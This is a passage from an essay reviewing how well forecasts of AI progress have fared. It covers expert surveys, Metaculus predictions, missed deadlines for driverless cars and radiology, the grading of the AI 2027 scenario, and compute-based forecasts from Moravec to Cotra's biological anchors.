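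The same questions produced good forecasts in 2016 and poor ones in 2022. Alexander suggests this is because respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the current date. Someone who always answers "six years" will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the milestone arrives in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, though the person gave the same answer both times. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date shifted later by three years.

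The answers support this explanation. In Alexander's tables, 15 of the 32 median dates from 2016 were exactly ten years away, and 16 of the 32 from 2022 were exactly five years away, so people seem to have chosen round numbers. The order in which they expected the milestones was also only weakly correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which the milestones came.

Forecasters did change their minds about mathematics. In 2016 their median date for AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates, was 2051, and in 2022 it was 2027. After AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the 2016 forecast looks far too late.

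### The date for high-level machine intelligence

Respondents to Grace's surveys also estimate when there will be a 50% chance of HLMI. HLMI covers every task, so it is a stricter standard than the one in an earlier survey, which asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Grace's respondents give a separate estimate of when machines will be able to take over every occupation. Their answers to the two questions differ by decades, even though the questions sound almost the same.

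| Survey | Respondents | HLMI (50% chance) | Years ahead | All occupations (50% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The figures for the latest survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Grace's team collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, so the newest figure in the series is almost two years old. The two dates for 2022 come from different reports of that year's survey.

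Over eight years, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years. Eight of those years had simply passed, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. Most of that shift, 13 years, came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The questions in 2023 were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but Grace and colleagues had widened the sample from researchers at two publication venues to researchers at six, so some of the shift may come from asking different people. Only about 10% of the researchers replied to the latest survey. Portfolio reports that it probably also included too few people from frontier developers, which now publish less at the venues where the survey found its participants.

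Before ChatGPT, the forecast date for HLMI had hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 and got a date of 2060. They also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Yet the researchers in the 2019 survey expected several near-term milestones sooner than before. Apparently, faster progress on particular tasks did little to change when they expected HLMI.

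These revisions are some evidence that the earlier dates were too late. Someone who expects to bring a forecast forward next year has a good reason to do so now, so a careful forecaster's revisions should go in both directions, but all of the researchers' revisions have made the date earlier. However, the researchers have made only three revisions, one of which was tiny, and the other two followed the same burst of progress in language models. HLMI has also not arrived, so nobody can know yet whether 2042 is a better forecast than 2061.

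A single year also hides how uncertain the respondents are. In 2023 they gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead, such as that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This range combines the questions about tasks and occupations, so it starts after the median date for HLMI.

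Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people make predictions and earn points for accuracy, have revised their dates in both directions. According to Alexander, the forecast on one of its questions about general AI began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and fell steeply again in April 2022, when Google showed that a larger language model improved much as earlier results had predicted. These forecasters reacted faster than the researchers, but it isn't clear that they reacted more sensibly.

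### The current expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. Its members make forecasts about once a month, so some can be checked soon afterward.

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult problems from programming contests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. By then, plenty of evidence that such forecasts tended to be too low was available to the panel, including the institute's own report on the 2022 tournament.

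A second set of forecasts can be checked at the end of 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which respondents forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year.

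When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts'. The experts' forecast will be too low if the horizon grows by more than about a tenth before January.

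The panel also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours, and the median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, whereas in the 2022 tournament they had expected slower progress.

For the panel's forecasts, AGI meant a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

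These dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Combining the two medians, a rough method, gives about a 40% chance by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s.

The question is also about what panellists will say, which differs slightly from what will be true. The Forecasting Research Institute once blurred this distinction. It asked panellists what share of the panel would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. Its report presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that readers objected and the institute corrected the wording.

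### The reply

Forecasters who underestimate progress on benchmarks don't necessarily underestimate AI progress in general. The best evidence comes from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with questions about developments six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023) checked the forecasts on those questions for bias in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

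Each forecast gave probabilities for a range of values, so Prieto could see where in that range the true value fell. If forecasters have no bias, the true values spread evenly over the range, with as many in the bottom tenth as in the top tenth. This was the case over all 69 questions, and Prieto found no sign that forecasters had generally expected faster or slower progress than occurred.

Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but that difference could be due to chance. When forecasters were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic, with the true value more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of their range than anywhere else in the lower half.

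Prieto mentions, but doubts, the reading that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effect on the world lags behind. These doubts seem justified. The questions on computing power included the total capacity of the world's top 500 supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers in a given half-year may depend mainly on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT or very soon after, so they can't show whether forecasters have underestimated its effects.

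The forecasts weren't very accurate, either. On Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, forecasts in this tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the site. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who treated every value in the range as equally likely would score zero. Because the forecasts were this poor, their lack of bias is only weak evidence that forecasters understood how fast AI was moving.

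A better reason to be careful about benchmarks is that doing well on them is easier than doing the work they represent. A benchmark needs problems that people can state completely and answers they can mark. Programs did well under those conditions in the 1950s, and the same conditions let developers train a model on thousands of similar problems and reward it for correct answers. Much paid work has neither. For example, a bank's telephone adviser has to work out what an upset customer wants, notice when the account details look odd, and decide when to fetch a manager.

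The milestones from 2016 fit this objection fairly well. Alexander judged that by June 2023 AI could answer factual questions better than an expert with a search engine, but still could not provide telephone banking as well as a person or fold laundry as well as the best humans. The median researcher had expected AI to manage the banking by 2022 and the laundry by about the middle of 2021.

The objection is somewhat weaker now than it was then. METR's tasks can take a skilled person hours, which makes them closer to real work than MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and the panel still seems to have underestimated progress on them. But they are software tasks, which a computer can often check automatically, while the panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A forecaster could have greatly underestimated progress on MATH in 2021, and underestimated progress on software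 in 2026, without predicting AGI too late, if the jobs that are hardest to test take AI as long to learn as the median expert expects.

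## The view that bold forecasts still come too early

While forecasting panels were underestimating test scores, several of the best-known people in technology were repeating the founders' mistake of predicting too early. They named years by which machines would replace radiologists, drive cars unaided or be smarter than any human, and those years passed without it happening. Someone who distrusts near dates can accept the whole record on benchmarks and still point to these claims, because they were about the world rather than tests and came from people who knew the technology well.

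### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped revive neural networks in 1986, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The five years in Hinton's forecast ran out in 2021 and the ten in late 2026, and hospitals still cannot find enough radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year and that vacancy rates were also at a record high. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

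He has a case on image analysis alone. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. But that was one disease on one kind of image, and radiologists also decide which scan to do, compare it with the patient's history and discuss the result with other doctors. His advice was about whether to train people for the whole job, and following it in 2016 would have worsened a shortage.

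Driverless cars have a longer list of missed dates.

| Who and when | Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels in a ride service | 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, closed in 2022 |
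| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such trip by the deadline |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla began paid rides in one city in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

Brin's forecast was only about three years off, which is good by the standards of this subject. The promises about scale were much less accurate. In February 2026 Waymo said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, so robotaxis are now a real business. But Waymo had only about 2,500 cars a few months earlier, and Musk had promised about 400 times as many for 2020.

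### AGI next year, and 90% of the code

Musk has also given several dates for AI that is smarter than people. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, or by mid-2025. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of that year and would happen no later than 2027.

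On an ordinary reading, the first two dates were wrong, because at the end of 2025 the best models still failed at plenty of work that office staff do every day. But Musk's date has moved back by only about a year and a half in five and a half years, whereas I. J. Good's moved back two years for every year that passed. Musk could therefore fairly say that his predicted date is getting closer. However, there is no agreed test for "smarter than any human", so he could declare success at almost any time.

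Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a claim that is much easier to check. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026. In October 2025 Amodei said that the 90% figure was already true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with, but it clearly wasn't true elsewhere. In February 2026 the finance chief of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that coding agents wrote about half of the company's code, which its engineers then reviewed. If agents wrote only half the code at one of the world's most advanced software companies, the prediction was wrong about code in general, though AI's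 share was rising very fast, as predicted.

These percentages also measure the share of code that AI writes, not the share of a programmer's work that it does. They depend on whether a company includes throwaway scripts or counts only the code it keeps. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and the rest on planning, testing and meetings. If AI writes 90% of the code, it saves at most 27% of the week, so the programmer works at most about 1.4 times as fast. Reviewing the AI's code reduces that gain.

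Anthropic has also predicted that "powerful AI" would probably emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, a deadline that hasn't quite passed. By "powerful AI" it meant, among other things, systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the prediction precise enough to be proved wrong, and argues that it is unlikely to come true. Its author gives Anthropic some credit for predicting anything, but wishes it had also made intermediate predictions that people could check.

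All of these claims are famous, several of them because they failed, so they aren't a fair sample of bold forecasts. A list of forecasts fixed in advance is better evidence. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes predictions for the following year and grades them afterwards. According to its *Predictions* (2026), the ten forecasts from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a widely read 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and finds three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four still open or too early to grade. Neither record is very good, but both are better than that of the driverless car forecasts in the table.

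### How the AI 2027 scenario has done

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, has been graded more thoroughly than any other bold forecast. It follows a fictional leading company month by month. In 2027 the company's AI takes over coding, then AI research, and by the end of the year it has built a superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond the best humans. Kokotajlo and his coauthors included many numbers so that people could check the scenario, and they graded the first of them in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

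They converted each prediction into a "pace of progress", where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which is a pace of roughly a third. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, was much slower than predicted. They had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%.

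Combining the categories gave a pace of between 58% and 66%, which the authors summarised as roughly 65%. The effect on a date is simple to work out. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months of progress take longer:

21 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months

The takeoff would then start around December 2027 and end in mid-2029, rather than ending in December 2027. The authors expected growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow, and adjusting for this moved their estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

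The authors graded themselves, which is an obvious weakness. They published their method and a spreadsheet, and a score of 65% is hardly flattering, but they still had to make choices that affect the answer. When they averaged the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They rejected those figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they considered less informative. That reason is sensible, but the takeoff would start in about April 2028 at a pace of 58% and in about May 2027 at a pace of 84%, so this one choice moves the date by almost a year.

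The worst score, 17% for "uplift" (the factor by which AI speeds up a company's research on AI software), also shows how hard some of these things are to measure. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, one of the authors said the score was low mostly because they had changed their minds about how much uplift there was at the start. After they published the scenario, METR released a trial in which experienced programmers took *longer* when they could use AI tools, and the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025. By the end of the year, they thought uplift had reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start of it.

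*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outside grader, was more favorable. It found that everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. That is about five months of predicted progress in six months, or 83% of the predicted pace, though the grader acknowledges that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

In the summer of 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their own figure to about 75% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, with a range of 70–90% depending on which measures they include and how they combine them. Part of the improvement may come from the new list of measures, which omits the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified. They also recorded some plain misses. For example, in the scenario the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but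 AI Futures Project found no sign of this.

At 75%, the authors expected an "automated coder" in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. They define an automated coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their personal median forecasts, which also drew on other evidence, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

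Three months later they changed their minds dramatically after reading METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on an investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If so, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the boldest in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

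All of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows the work down. It is therefore too early to count *AI 2027* among the bold forecasts that failed. It is also too early to call it a success, because the estimate covers only one company, METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a long review of the reactions, thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

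### Forecasts made for 2025

*AI 2027* is the work of a few people, but a larger group with similar views took part in a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the results with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which had run the survey. Most respondents had found it through AI Digest's newsletter and posts. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the AI researchers in Grace's surveys did. If bold forecasters always expect too much, this group should have overestimated AI's progress in 2025.

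| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score before 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

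The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but the result was later corrected to 72.6%, which made the forecast 13 points too low.

Epoch AI suggests that people underestimated Cybench partly because they judged it by how hard it looked instead of extending the trend. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The error on SWE-bench Verified may be due mostly to flaws in the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, the ones models often failed, and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved everything else would have scored about 84%,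 so a model that hadn't seen the answers probably couldn't have reached the forecast of 88%.

The respondents did worse on events outside the tests, with some forecasts too low and others too high. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

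There was no statistically significant difference in survey performance between people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later. Evidently, someone can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be decades too early or too late about HLMI.

### The Metaculus date

On a long-running Metaculus question, forecasters predict when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI. To count, one system has to pass several tests, including a version of the Turing test and an old Atari game. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020, but the question was still open when that month ended.

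The date then slipped by ten months in about 17 months. It was October 2027 in early 2025, according to a saved copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. It was June 2028 in Metaculus' list of questions from June 2026, and August 2028 a month later. In July 2026, a sceptic could have cited this as evidence that the crowd was slowly learning it had been too hopeful.

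By late October that argument no longer held. Metaculus's forecast date for weakly general AI was then 3 September 2027, almost a year earlier than in July and slightly earlier than at the start of 2025. Its date for the first fully general AI, a harder question, moved from October 2032 to November 2030 over the same three months. Both changes came before METR published its findings on Anthropic. The middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI still covers a wide range, from September 2026 to November 2029.

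### Why some forecasts are too early and others too late

Much of the difference comes from what people were forecasting. A year after Hinton's speech, a program could beat radiologists at spotting pneumonia, but a hospital still can't run its radiology department without radiologists. The gap is large even within programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as it can on METR's tests when the results are easy and inexpensive to check. On tasks chosen at random from the work inside AI companies, it can handle only a half or a third of the length it can on METR's tests. The most convenient tasks it can handle are therefore 40 to 60 times as long as the ordinary ones. If the length AI can handle doubled every six months, closing a 50-fold gap would take almost three years.

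The author, a specialist, knew that tests overstate AI's abilities but still expected the first of these gaps to be about fourfold, not twentyfold.

Real-world use of AI does not always lag behind forecasts. AI companies earned almost twice as much in 2025 as a very optimistic group had expected, and revenue usually reflects real use rather than test scores. But replacing people tends to take longer than predicted. A programmer will pay for a tool that writes half the code, and a radiologist may be glad of one that flags suspicious scans, but a car without a steering wheel has to handle every road and all the weather it meets. Hinton, Ford and Musk all predicted that machines would replace people, which can take much longer than helping them because the last few percent of a job can be harder to automate than all the rest.

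The other difference is whose forecasts people remember. If a hundred people each name a year, a newspaper has little reason to quote the one in the middle. The people with the earliest dates also often have something to sell, as Musk did when he promised a million robotaxis at an event for Tesla's investors. Even *AI 2027* set its scenario earlier than its writers' median forecasts. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the group's model gave December 2028.

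This means the most quoted forecasters can be too early even when the typical forecaster is too late, which is roughly what happened for test scores since 2021. But a whole community's combined forecast can also be too early, as the January 2026 date on Metaculus was.

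## The view that computing power predicts better than opinion

Most of the forecasts so far depend on somebody's judgement of how hard the remaining problems are. Other forecasters have tried to avoid that judgement by extending a trend, which has sometimes worked. Russell and Norvig got the right year for chess by extending a line of ratings, after experts had got it wrong for decades. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than someone who assumed that current trends would continue. Supporters think computing power is an especially good trend to extend, because it has grown by fairly steady multiples for about a century and neural networks improve with more of it.

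The method has three steps. The forecaster estimates how much compute a machine would need to match a person, projects how much compute people will be able to afford each year, and finds the year in which the second figure reaches the first. If affordable compute grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is:

years = log₁₀(compute needed ÷ compute affordable now) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

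The predicted date depends on the logarithm of the compute required, so even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date only a little. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the forecast only five years early. An error in the growth rate can move the date much more. Over 30 years, doubling every year multiplies compute by about a billion, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 33,000.

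### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

Hans Moravec came to the method after trying, in the early 1970s, to make a computer see in three dimensions and finding the machine far too slow. His supervisor, McCarthy, thought that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls how he came to the opposite view and how his estimates changed over the next thirty years.

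Moravec's most careful estimate, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because scientists understood it unusually well and robots already did something similar. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

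Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, which ran at the equivalent of about a thirtieth of that speed. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the near-equal strength of the two players seemed to support the estimate. The check is weak because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

Some supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he didn't expect anyone to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He therefore forecast when a computer costing about $1,000 would reach the target. The table compares his forecasts with those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

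| Forecast | Brain's needs (operations per second) | Machine | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 20 years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
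| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 of computing | Around 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 of computing | Around 2023 |

Moravec's dates slipped by about forty years between 1974 and the mid-1980s, mainly because nobody offered the money. After that they hardly moved.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* has a fictional Moravec predict strong AI around 2010, and presents the prediction as an early example of a method that never works. The year seems to come from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010 and that a $1,000 computer would do so by 2030. The supercomputer came early. By 2004, Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second. But Moravec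 had given up on an AI supercomputer by the mid-1980s, so treating 2010 as his date for human-level AI is unfair. His later article *Rise of the Robots* predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

He also foresaw something close to how AI companies now work. Large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would learn from big sets of examples, and the makers would copy the results into many cheaper machines. But he based his dates only on the compute needed to run a mind, not to train it.

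Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, though elsewhere in the essay he gave the date as around 2020. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, halved the estimate but kept the 2023 date.

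Kurzweil thought that growth in computing power was speeding up. By his figures, the amount of computing a dollar could buy took three years to double in the early 1900s, two years by mid-century and only one year by 2001. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected engineers to get the software largely by scanning brains and copying their design. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicted in 2005 that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029 and that the "singularity", when technology changes too fast for people to follow, would arrive in about 2045.

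Hardware has improved more slowly than he expected, according to his own later data. In Bessemer Venture Partners' interview *AI escape velocity*, he presented a chart running to 2023. The last machine on it did 130 billion calculations a second per inflation-adjusted dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is about 1/77 of his 2005 target. His published formula gives about 4.5 billion for $1,000 in 2001, so computing per dollar has doubled roughly every 18 months since then, not every year. At that pace, $1,000 will buy his target of 10¹⁶ calculations a second in about 2032.

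The same figure only just meets Moravec's target of 10¹⁴ for the 2020s. The last machine on the chart was Google's, though, so nobody could have bought one for $1,000. By his estimate, hardware is now cheap enough for human-level robots, but the robots have not arrived. Either matching the brain takes more computing power than he thought, or hardware was never the main obstacle.

At the end of 2009, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, projected in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that the fastest supercomputers would reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP a second by 2020. Without using an estimate of the brain's computing power, he concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer, and that the main question was whether researchers would find the right algorithms. His most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, his mean estimate was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance that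 it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

A commenter, Carl Shulman, asked how Legg could be 90% sure when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg said the few people he had asked broadly agreed with him, but admitted they were probably a biased sample. By 2011 he was giving a 90% chance that advanced AI would arrive by 2050.

The supercomputer forecast was good, since the first machine to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test did so in 2022. On the usual view, AGI did not arrive by the year Legg considered most likely, though he also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it came.

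The reasoning Legg later gave for his forecast has held up better than the date. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil. He reasoned that if compute and data both kept growing exponentially, methods that could use huge amounts of both would become more valuable, so people would probably find some. He also expected that in the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. This describes large language models quite well, but Legg was recalling what he had thought more than twenty years earlier, and his 2009 post doesn't mention it. He still gave only a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, meaning a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can.

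Nobody has settled how much computing power it takes to match the human brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* (2020) and thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. This is ten times Moravec's figure and a tenth of Kurzweil's later one. But Carlsmith didn't rule out a requirement a million times higher.

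### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, produced the most thorough version of the method in 2020. She used it to forecast the arrival of *transformative* AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, unlike HLMI and AGI, though later writers usually treat her forecast as one about AGI.

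Cotra's main improvement was to ask how much compute it would take to *train* the system. The model has four inputs:

1. The compute that training transformative AI would take with the algorithms of 2020.
2. How fast better algorithms reduce that amount.
3. How fast compute gets cheaper.
4. How much somebody will spend on computing for one training run.

For the first input, she used several quantities from biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

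| Anchor | What it assumes | Rough compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain does while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting hours or days | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting months or years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
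| Genome | The network has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes what all animal brains did during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The lifetime figure assumes a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. The "horizon" is how long the system has to work before anyone can tell whether it did well. A network may need an enormous number of attempts to learn, so if each attempt takes a thousand times as long, training takes a thousand times as much compute. Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors was high enough.

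The largest language model in 2020, GPT-3, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra projected how quickly the other three inputs would close the gap, and her median date was in the early 2050s.

### The input that was wrong

Two people later rebuilt the forecast, and Scott Alexander reported their results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of both models with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years.

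Cotra and Davidson predicted spending and the price of compute well. In effect, they predicted the boom in data centres, which the forecasters in the 2022 tournament missed badly. They made a smaller error in ignoring the possibility that companies would run each training job for longer. Their serious mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make compute about 30% more effective each year, when Epoch AI's estimate was about 200%.

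Multiplied together, their inputs gave growth in effective compute of 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold on Epoch AI's numbers. Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to a requirement of about 10³⁵ means crossing twelve factors of ten:

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 21.6 years

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 11.7 years

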